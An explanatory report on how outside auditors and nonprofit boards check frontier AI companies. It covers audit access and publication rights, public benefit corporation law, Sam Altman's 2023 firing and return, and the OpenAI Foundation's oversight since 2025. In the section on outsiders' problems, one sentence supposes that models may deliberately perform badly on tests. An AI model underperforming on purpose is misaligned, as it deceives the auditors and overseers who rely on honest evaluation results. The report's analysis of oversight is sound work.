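# Auditors and nonprofit boards as checks on AI companies: how they work and where they fail

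## What outside auditors and nonprofit boards are meant to do

Outside auditors and nonprofit boards are two checks on frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. An auditor examines a company's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using information the public does not have, then reports its conclusion. A nonprofit board, or a trust doing similar work, holds legal power over the company. For example, it might choose the company's directors and, through them, replace the chief executive or hold back a product.

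OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and a nonprofit still controls the business that grew out of it. Its rival Anthropic has a trust that elects some or most of its directors. Outside audits of frontier developers are newer. Six companies promised to use external auditors in the White House accord, a voluntary agreement dated 29 September 2026.

### The problem for outsiders

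Suppose a developer announces that its new model will refuse to help anyone build a biological weapon, and that nobody could steal the model from its servers. An insurer or a legislator would want to check these claims, but nearly all the evidence is inside the company, in test results, training records, security logs and minutes of the executive meeting that set the release date. Some of it should stay there, because a full account of how a safeguard works would also help people get around it. Most people would also struggle to interpret the test results. For these reasons, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that transparency alone is not enough to verify such claims.

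The company also gains from a favourable account because it is competing for customers and investment. The staff who judge whether a model is safe work for the same executives who want to sell it. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. Even honest staff who have spent a year on a model together can talk each other out of their doubts, which psychologists call groupthink. An outsider who reads the published results has no good way to tell under what conditions the company ran a test, or whether it dropped an awkward finding before publication.

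Outside auditing will probably get harder. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for chosen customers, where tests of the public product would miss them. Criminals already misuse AI systems, which gives companies a real reason to publish less about their safeguards. Models may also start performing badly on tests on purpose, and an outsider who sees only their answers would struggle to notice.

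Careful companies also lose out if buyers cannot tell them from careless ones, because a careless company can make the same safety claims while spending less on safety. Economists call this adverse selection, and it is one reason a developer might want an auditor.

### What an auditor does

An auditor gets around the confidentiality problem by inspecting a company's records on the public's behalf. The company opens its records on condition that the auditor keeps them secret, and the auditor gives the public a conclusion that leaves out the sensitive parts. Accountants have long audited company finances this way. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier developers verify particular claims, such as how much computing power went into a training run, and also judge the company's conduct against its own safety policies, the law and good industry practice. The auditors would need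 access to the model's internals, the training process and records of how executives reached their decisions, and they would need to interview staff.

Under the proposal, the audit would also cover the whole company, because a model that passes every test can still do harm if someone steals it or if staff use a riskier version internally. Readers can conclude more from an audit when the auditor took less on the company's word, and the proposal includes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for stating how much the auditor took on trust. Much current work is narrower than an audit. Evaluators test a model or review a company's risk assessment without necessarily looking at how the company runs.

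There is some evidence that outside testers find safety problems. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and identified safety problems that the developers then fixed. Those developers were willing to act, so these cases don't show what happens when a developer disagrees. Several of the researchers also have an interest in whether outside testing is found to work, since they work at METR and Apollo Research, organisations that evaluate frontier models.

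The main weakness of outside auditors is that they usually cannot stop a company from acting. If an auditor reports that a safeguard does not work, the company can release the model anyway. The report matters only if somebody else acts on it, such as a customer who stops buying or a regulator with the power to fine. The company also tends to set the terms of the audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is made public.

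### What a board does, and to whom it answers

A board can fire the chief executive, refuse a budget or block a release, which an auditor cannot do. But directors usually lack independent information about the company. Most have other jobs, and the papers they read before a meeting come from the executives they are supposed to supervise. In principle, an audit could give them information they can act on. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to the board and a shortened one to the public.

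Directors have a legal fiduciary duty, which means they must manage the organization with care on someone else's behalf and not use their position for private gain. A director who steers a contract to her brother's firm without telling the board has probably breached this duty, but one who studies a decision, votes honestly and turns out to be wrong usually has not. For AI companies, the important question is whose interests the directors must serve.

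Shareholders in an ordinary company can sue directors who fail them. A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its mission, and they may not take a share of its earnings, as The Conversation notes in an article on OpenAI. The people a charity is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, generally cannot sue its directors. Enforcement falls to state attorneys general, who decide whether to act. Former OpenAI employees and other charities therefore petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose and block its planned restructuring, as Fortune (2025) reported.

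A public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between the two. It can pay profits to shareholders, but under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) its board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The same section of the code, which PocketLaw reproduces, limits this duty by adding that directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Somebody harmed by a PBC's model therefore could not sue the directors for balancing these interests badly. That leaves the shareholders to enforce the duty, and they gain the most when the board gives more weight to profit.

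Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013, but its Court of Chancery did not rule on their directors' duties until 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private PBC needed cash and raised it from two existing investors, one of whom had two nominees on the board. The investors received debt that they could convert into shares, which would raise their stake in the company from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal.

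In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a different aim even in such a sale, because they must weigh all three interests, and he dismissed the claims. Under the statute, a PBC director meets the duty to weigh them if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

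The PBC form therefore gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit and a defence if shareholders complain, but it does rather little to make them prioritise safety. The plaintiffs in the case complained mainly about money, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a board neglects the public benefit.

Outsiders may not even learn how the board struck the balance. A Delaware PBC has to report on its public benefit, but according to JD Supra it need not file the report publicly or have a third party certify it, unless its own charter requires this. (The Conversation describes the report as one that a PBC owes to the public too, which does not match the Delaware rule.)

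### Who governs five of the developers

| Developer | Legal position | Board in charge | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC | OpenAI Group's board | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | PBC | Anthropic's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some or most directors, and shareholders the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders |
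| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Meta's board | Shareholders, with most votes in the chief executive's hands |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | SpaceX's board | Shareholders, with about 85% of votes in Elon Musk's hands |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic let a body with no financial stake in the usual sense choose directors. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, but it is a charity with no shareholders to enrich. At the other three, anyone who wants the board to put safety first has to persuade shareholders or the person who controls their votes.

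DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, but Google called off the talks, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), which reported that the managers thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. In 2023 Google merged the unit with Google Brain, its other large AI lab. Google can also change the unit's internal checks as it likes. In August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbyists. Some inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models.

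xAI went the other way and gave up a check it already had. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a PBC. That status brought more outside scrutiny than Delaware's does: Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder. In May 2024 xAI dropped the status without announcing it, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relates, citing CNBC and state records. A year later Fortune was still listing xAI among the PBCs. A promise in a company's charter is not worth much if the people it binds can delete it, and in this case few outsiders noticed for a long time.

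SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) reports that the company claims "controlled company" status, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors. Only its audit committee must consist entirely of independent directors, and audit committees usually deal with the accounts. Meta has the same status because of its chief executive's votes, although most of its directors are independent.

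Musk chairs SpaceX's board and, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, holds 85% of the vote. A shareholder who objected would also have difficulty challenging him in court. SpaceX's bylaws require shareholders to bring claims individually, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026) reports that shareholders need to hold tens of billions of dollars in stock to sue on the company's behalf.

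### Four questions to ask of any check

The same four questions are useful for a trust, a nonprofit board and a firm of auditors, even though these organisations have little in common.

- Who appoints the check, and who pays it? An auditor whose client can drop it next year has a reason to be gentle. A director whom the chief executive picked may feel much the same.
- What can it see? This covers documents and models, and also whether the check can interview staff alone or has to rely on what executives hand over.
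- What can it make happen? Some bodies can remove a chief executive or stop a release, and others can only recommend. A power that exists on paper may also be too costly to use.
- What may it tell the public? Publication rights are the terms that decide what an evaluator may publish, and whether the company can block or redact it.

### What a clean report is worth

An invented example shows why whether an auditor can find problems and whether the public learns of them should be considered together. Suppose an auditor visits 1,000 companies, 300 of which have a serious safety problem. It has a 50% chance of finding each problem and never raises a false alarm. Each finding has a 50% chance of reaching the public. If it doesn't, the public sees a clean report.

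Of the 300 companies with a serious problem, the auditor catches 150, and the public hears about 75. The other 225 get clean reports, and so do the 700 companies with nothing wrong. Of the 925 companies with clean reports, then, about 24% have a serious problem, so a clean report only lowers the chance of one from 30% to 24%.

In general, let *d* be the chance that the auditor finds a problem that exists, and *p* the chance that a finding gets published. With the same starting point of 30%, the chance of a problem after a clean report is

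0.3(1 − *dp*) / [0.3(1 − *dp*) + 0.7]

If the auditor gets much better access, so that *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while *p* stays at 0.5, the chance falls to 19%. Even a perfect auditor, with *d* = 1, would only bring it down to about 18% if half of its findings stayed private. But if *d* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.95, the chance drops to 6%. The formula uses only the product of the two numbers, so a low value of one limits how much raising the other can help. If an auditor sees everything but may publish nothing, the chance stays at 30%. To get it down to 5%, the product has to reach about 0.88, or roughly 0.94 for each number if they are equal.

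Who pays the auditor can affect both numbers, since an auditor who wants next year's contract might look less carefully and agree to leave something out. The formula leaves out the power to make changes, because it concerns only what a reader should believe. A board might fix a problem without the public ever hearing about it, and a company might ignore one that has been widely reported.

The example treats every finding as equally likely to come out, but a company has the most reason to block the worst ones, so real life is probably worse in this respect. A partial remedy is to let the auditor say that the company has blocked a finding, even if the auditor cannot say what it was. In the first example, the 75 companies with blocked findings would then no longer have clean reports, and the chance of a problem behind a clean report would fall from 24% to about 18% without the auditor finding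 anything more.

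## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the failed firing of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the legal power to do it and a majority of the votes. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board.

### A charity in charge of a business

The nonprofit lab initially relied on donations. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave $38 million in the years after 2015, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In early 2018 he proposed to take control of the lab, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla, his car company. Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026),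 and Musk left the board that year.

The founders still needed far more money than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI created what it called a "capped-profit" company, a subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited how much they could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit owned the management company that controlled the subsidiary, so the nonprofit's directors could appoint or dismiss the chief executive of the whole business. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Investors accepted in writing that the mission came ahead of their profits. The directors could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, after which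 Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would not cover new systems.

Microsoft, by far the largest investor, put in $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It had no seat on the board and no right to attend its meetings, but it had influence in other ways. OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft could already build the existing models into its own products.

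### Six directors

Three directors left during 2023 and the others could not agree on replacements, so the board had six members by the autumn. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

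That October Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's more cautious approach. Altman objected to it, and Toner later said that he lied to other directors to get her off the board. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whom Willison (2023) quoted that November, guessed that the paper was a pretext for gaining control of the board. Without Toner the board would have had five members, and Altman could have expected to win votes three to two with Brockman and Sutskever on his side. That majority could then have chosen new directors.

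Sutskever had turned against Altman and was collecting evidence. With him, the outsiders had four of the six votes, enough to remove both Altman and Brockman if nobody changed their mind.

### Five days in November

The four directors voted on Thursday, 16 November, to fire Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim CEO, according to the newsletter article *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. They told Altman in a video call around midday on Friday and announced the decision soon afterwards. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He could have kept his job, but he resigned that evening.

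The directors wrote in their announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no example. The news surprised nearly everyone outside the boardroom. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman had been the main speaker at OpenAI's first developer conference (Fortune, 2023).

On Saturday an OpenAI executive told staff in a memo that the board had not fired Altman for malfeasance, which left them with even less explanation. Investors pressed for Altman's return. He set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that their account fits badly with Altman's claim that he had meant to accept the firing until others fought back. According to his phone records,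 Altman was on calls for more than twelve hours a day.

The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. For many employees, this was the first real chance to sell their shares for a large sum. With Altman gone, the sale might well collapse.

Talks about Altman's return broke down on Sunday. The directors replaced Murati, who was by then trying to bring him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear asked the directors why they had fired Altman and then wrote publicly that they had not removed him "over any specific disagreement on safety", according to Imperial College London's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Late on Sunday night, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would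 join Microsoft to run a new AI research team.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter telling the board that they might follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. By that evening more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

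The signatories also claimed that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Toner explained part of this in a December interview with the Wall Street Journal, which Fortune (2023) summarised. She said a lawyer for the company had told the directors that they would breach their fiduciary duty if OpenAI fell apart, which Toner called an "intimidation tactic". She argued that OpenAI was an unusual organisation and that its mission came first. Her reading of a charity director's duty is fair but incomplete, because directors also have to look after what the charity owns, and this charity owned very little besides its control of the company.

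The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of three. Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. D'Angelo was the only director to stay. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer. The share sale later went ahead.

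### What the directors say Altman kept from them

Toner gave no details until May 2024, when she said in a podcast interview that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Their answer is reasonable, since hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Toner has since put the point more mildly. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, she cited the launch as an example of how fast companies make decisions under competitive pressure.

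Her claims about safety approvals are more serious, and they are easier to check because approval committees normally keep records. OpenAI had a joint safety committee with Microsoft. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were relying on Altman to tell them whether the company's safety process worked, and on this account he told them it had worked when it had not, although he might have misremembered which enhancements were approved.

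The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in young companies. Altman replied that he did not benefit from it. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name temporarily because this was the quickest way to start it, and in 2024 it moved control to someone else. Even if Altman never earned anything from the fund, he had presented himself to the board as a director with no financial interest in the company, and his colleagues could not judge a possible conflict of interest they did not know about.

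Then in October 2023, according to Toner, two executives complained to the board about Altman himself. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024) takes its title from her account of what they said. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that several senior leaders had shared "grave concerns" and believed that Altman had cultivated "a toxic culture of lying", as BGR reported. The most damaging evidence seems to have come from Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of material, mostly Slack messages, and sent it to the outside directors in a self-deleting form because he feared what Altman would do if he found out.

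Altman has not accepted this picture, though he has conceded parts of it. People who were on a call between him and the board after the firing told The New Yorker that when the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, he answered "I can't change my personality". Altman does not recall saying this, but Mowshowitz points out that he does not deny it. In March 2024 Altman said he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter with more grace. Taylor and Summers wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him highly forthcoming. They were in a good position to judge those six months, but their experience is weak evidence about the years before, because a chief executive who has just lost his job over candour, and whose messages lawyers are reading, has good reason to be candid for a while.

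### The WilmerHale review

The new board oversaw the investigation. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024.

The lawyers concluded that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the firing. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) repeats the contrast in OpenAI's summary between this loss of trust and worries about AI safety. The lawyers accepted that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They criticised the directors for giving the main people affected no warning, holding no full inquiry and giving Altman no chance to answer. The old board had expected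 the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

OpenAI returned Altman to the board on the same day. It published a summary of the findings that takes a couple of minutes to read, but did not publish any of the evidence.

WilmerHale had much better access than most outside reviewers of AI companies get. The review's weaknesses were that its client was a committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the deal that had brought Altman back, and that the company decided what the public would learn. Taylor and Summers may have been scrupulous, but outsiders have to take that on trust.

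The published conclusions are also narrower than they sound. Very little conduct would *mandate* removing a chief executive, so Altman could have misled the directors several times without meeting that standard. The summary leaves out whether he gave them a false account of the GPT-4 approvals, which WilmerHale could presumably have settled from the committee's records. Concerns about trust and safety also overlap, because Altman's account of the safety process was part of what the directors say they could no longer trust. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

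### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He accused them of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and he asked the court to remove both men and make the defendants give up as much as $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Lawyers also questioned witnesses under oath about Altman's firing, although the case was not about it.

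Sutskever gave one of the fullest accounts in an October 2025 deposition (sworn questioning before a trial). He testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another, and a separate memo about Brockman. He said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year while he waited for a board without a majority of Altman's friends. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussion.

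Parts of the same testimony help Altman. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of the allegations with the people they concerned. He also said that the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced. So the deposition confirms that a senior insider made the charge of dishonesty in writing before the firing, but not that every item in the memo was true.

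The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI lasted three weeks in Oakland, California, and hours of the testimony centred on Altman's integrity, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates, which International Business Times gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim.

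The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even a successful appeal would only reopen the questions of what the founders promised their donors and whether they enriched themselves. A new jury would consider whether Altman was honest with his directors in 2023 mainly to decide whether to believe him.

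### Why the firing failed

The directors may have been wrong about Altman. Nine in ten employees signed a letter calling for his return, and Sutskever changed his mind in three days. But the employees had not seen the memos when they signed, and many stood to lose a lot of money if the company broke up. Sutskever's regret is harder to discount, because he knew the evidence better than anyone. However, he wrote at the time that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, which suggests that the consequences changed his mind, and he did not withdraw the allegations. Toner and McCauley still stand by the decision. If the directors' account of the safety approvals and the fund is roughly right, they had good grounds to look for a new chief executive, though perhaps not to dismiss Altman overnight.

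There is better evidence that the board lacked information. It learned about some safety approvals late, and it heard about Altman's management from executives who came forward on their own. Toner told SRF that the directors did not get the information they needed to do their job. The lack of information also helps to explain the secrecy and the haste. The directors had no investigators of their own, so to test what Murati and Sutskever had told them, they would have had to question other people who worked for Altman, any of whom might have warned him. An outside auditor with a right to see the safety committee's records could have checked the GPT-4 claim a year earlier, without depending on anyone's loyalty. Toner now wants AI companies to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim.

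But lack of information cannot be the whole explanation, since the directors thought they knew enough to act and still lost. They certainly explained themselves badly. Their one sentence about candour gave no examples, so employees had to guess what Altman had done, and then the memo and Shear's statement ruled out the guesses that would have justified a sudden dismissal. The directors may have kept quiet to protect the executives who had confided in them, and lawyers usually advise saying little. But their silence let critics describe the firing as a whim for a whole weekend. A fuller account on the Friday might have kept some employees from signing, and Murati would have found it harder to change sides if staff had known she was a source of the complaints. Still, a few examples of Altman misleading the board probably would not have persuaded hundreds of people to give up their share sale.

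The board had more legal power than practical power. Nobody went to court to overturn the firing or showed that the board had exceeded its authority. The employees' letter asked the directors to resign, which would have been unnecessary if the employees could have ignored them. But the directors could not keep the company going without its staff. Microsoft had the computers, a licence to the existing models and an open offer of jobs, so the employees could leave together and lose little. If they had left, the same people would have carried on the same work inside an ordinary company that answers to its shareholders, and the nonprofit would have controlled a company without staff. The board's own standard was the mission, and by that standard this outcome was arguably worse than having Altman back.

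Microsoft's offer therefore probably did more to defeat the board than any mistake the directors made that week, though their silence made it easier for staff to accept. The WIRED article on Imperial College London's website quotes one view that if the board really was powerless, "exposing that it was powerless was probably a good thing". But "powerless" is a slight overstatement, because the directors did force an investigation and kept Altman off the board for more than three months. They might have achieved more with the same four votes if they had first lined up a permanent successor, won over some of the senior staff, and asked Microsoft what it would do. The nonprofit kept its right to remove directors when OpenAI restructured in 2025, but a board that uses that right will still need most of the employees to keep working.

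## The OpenAI Foundation since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit subsidiary with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose investors can own shares with no cap on their profits. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26% of the company and kept the right to choose the company's directors.

OpenAI originally wanted the nonprofit to stop overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent more than a year reviewing the plans. Both were involved because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and charitable assets in California. They agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for promises from OpenAI.

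### What OpenAI promised

California set out its conditions in a signed memorandum of understanding (MOU) dated 27 October 2025 (California Department of Justice, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced very similar conditions a day later.

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, called Class N. As long as it holds them, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The MOU applies "sole" only to appointments, so it leaves open whether anyone else could also remove a director. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, such as changing its stated mission, selling material assets, or creating other shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation's board may choose to give up the Class N shares.

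On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter bars the PBC's directors from balancing interests as the law normally requires. They must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...". Read strictly, this also rules out considering the Foundation's own financial interest, since the Foundation is a stockholder.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who criticised the restructuring, regards this rule as the most important concession. But it would be hard to catch a director breaking it. A director could sincerely believe that AGI will benefit humanity most if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. Staying ahead takes revenue, so the director could easily come to see a financial argument as one about the mission. OpenAI has also not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security issues.

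A scholar of nonprofit accountability noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The change may show how OpenAI wants to be seen, but it probably matters less legally than it seems, because the MOU ties both organisations to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the safety rule applies whatever the tax form says.

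The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The MOU also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board. The chair can attend all meetings of that board and its committees as an observer, and receives the same information as its members. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring. The MOU does not stop the committee's other members from sitting on both boards.

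This is a lot of power for a charity's committee. But the MOU is clearest about releases, and a model can do harm before release. Whether the SSC could stop a training run or a dangerous test probably depends on the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

### What the attorneys general can do

The Foundation must give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review any of these changes. The Foundation must also notify him before any material change to the SSC's authority. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

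Bonta gets notice of changes but cannot veto them. To stop one, he has to go to court, and the MOU sends disputes under it to the San Francisco Superior Court. The MOU sets no fines for broken promises, but it reserves all of Bonta's other legal rights, and his decision not to object depends on OpenAI having given him all the important facts. He could in principle reopen the matter if OpenAI misled him, but undoing the restructuring now that investors have put in tens of billions of dollars would be much harder than blocking it would have been.

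Opinions differed at the time on how much the two officials had won. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome substantially better than the first plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent.

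Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board arguably tried to do so when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, but the attempt failed, which mostly supports Weissman's point.

### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation can restrain the PBC only if its directors are willing to overrule the PBC's board, and most of them also sit on that board.

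| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the PBC's board | Only on the Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 9 | 8 | 1 (Kolter) |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 (Kolter) |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 (Kolter and Paul Christiano) |

OpenAI explains in *Our structure* that directors who sit on both boards help the mission and commercial success to "advance together" and avoid fragmented governance. This argument has some merit, because the old nonprofit board struggled to find out what was happening inside the company, and a shared director at least sees the company's papers.

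The drawback is that most of the Foundation's directors supervise their own decisions. If the PBC's board backs a risky plan and the question then goes to the Foundation's board, nine of its eleven members will be judging a plan they have just considered as directors of the company. To replace the PBC's board, those nine would have to remove themselves. A majority of the Foundation's board is six votes, so the two directors without a PBC seat would need at least four of the other nine to join them.

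Many of the shared directors also have business ties to OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain counted six people with such ties among the ten on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined. Altman has investments in companies that supply or work with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's company Quora is a large customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Larry Summers resigned in November 2025, which left eight directors. The OpenAI Foundation announced two more in July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY. Both companies buy OpenAI's products.

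These ties vary a lot in strength. A bank that uses ChatGPT could switch to another supplier, and it might prefer a careful one. Taylor's company depends more directly on what OpenAI releases and when. The MOU requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent. It rules out employees and managers but otherwise lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies.

The MOU also required the Foundation to have a second director without a PBC seat within a year. Paul Christiano filled that place on 9 September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies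 how to tell whether a model could threaten the people who built it. He later worked on AI safety for the US government.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make this risk acceptable. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

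Christiano's appointment reduced the share of Foundation directors who also sit on the PBC's board from 90% to 82%, which changes little in a vote. The appointment probably matters more inside the SSC, where Kolter now has a colleague who knows how OpenAI trains models and holds no seat on the PBC's board. Christiano could also resign and explain why, which would embarrass OpenAI more than most resignations. But he is still a part-time director and can only ask about problems he hears of.

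### A charity whose wealth is OpenAI stock
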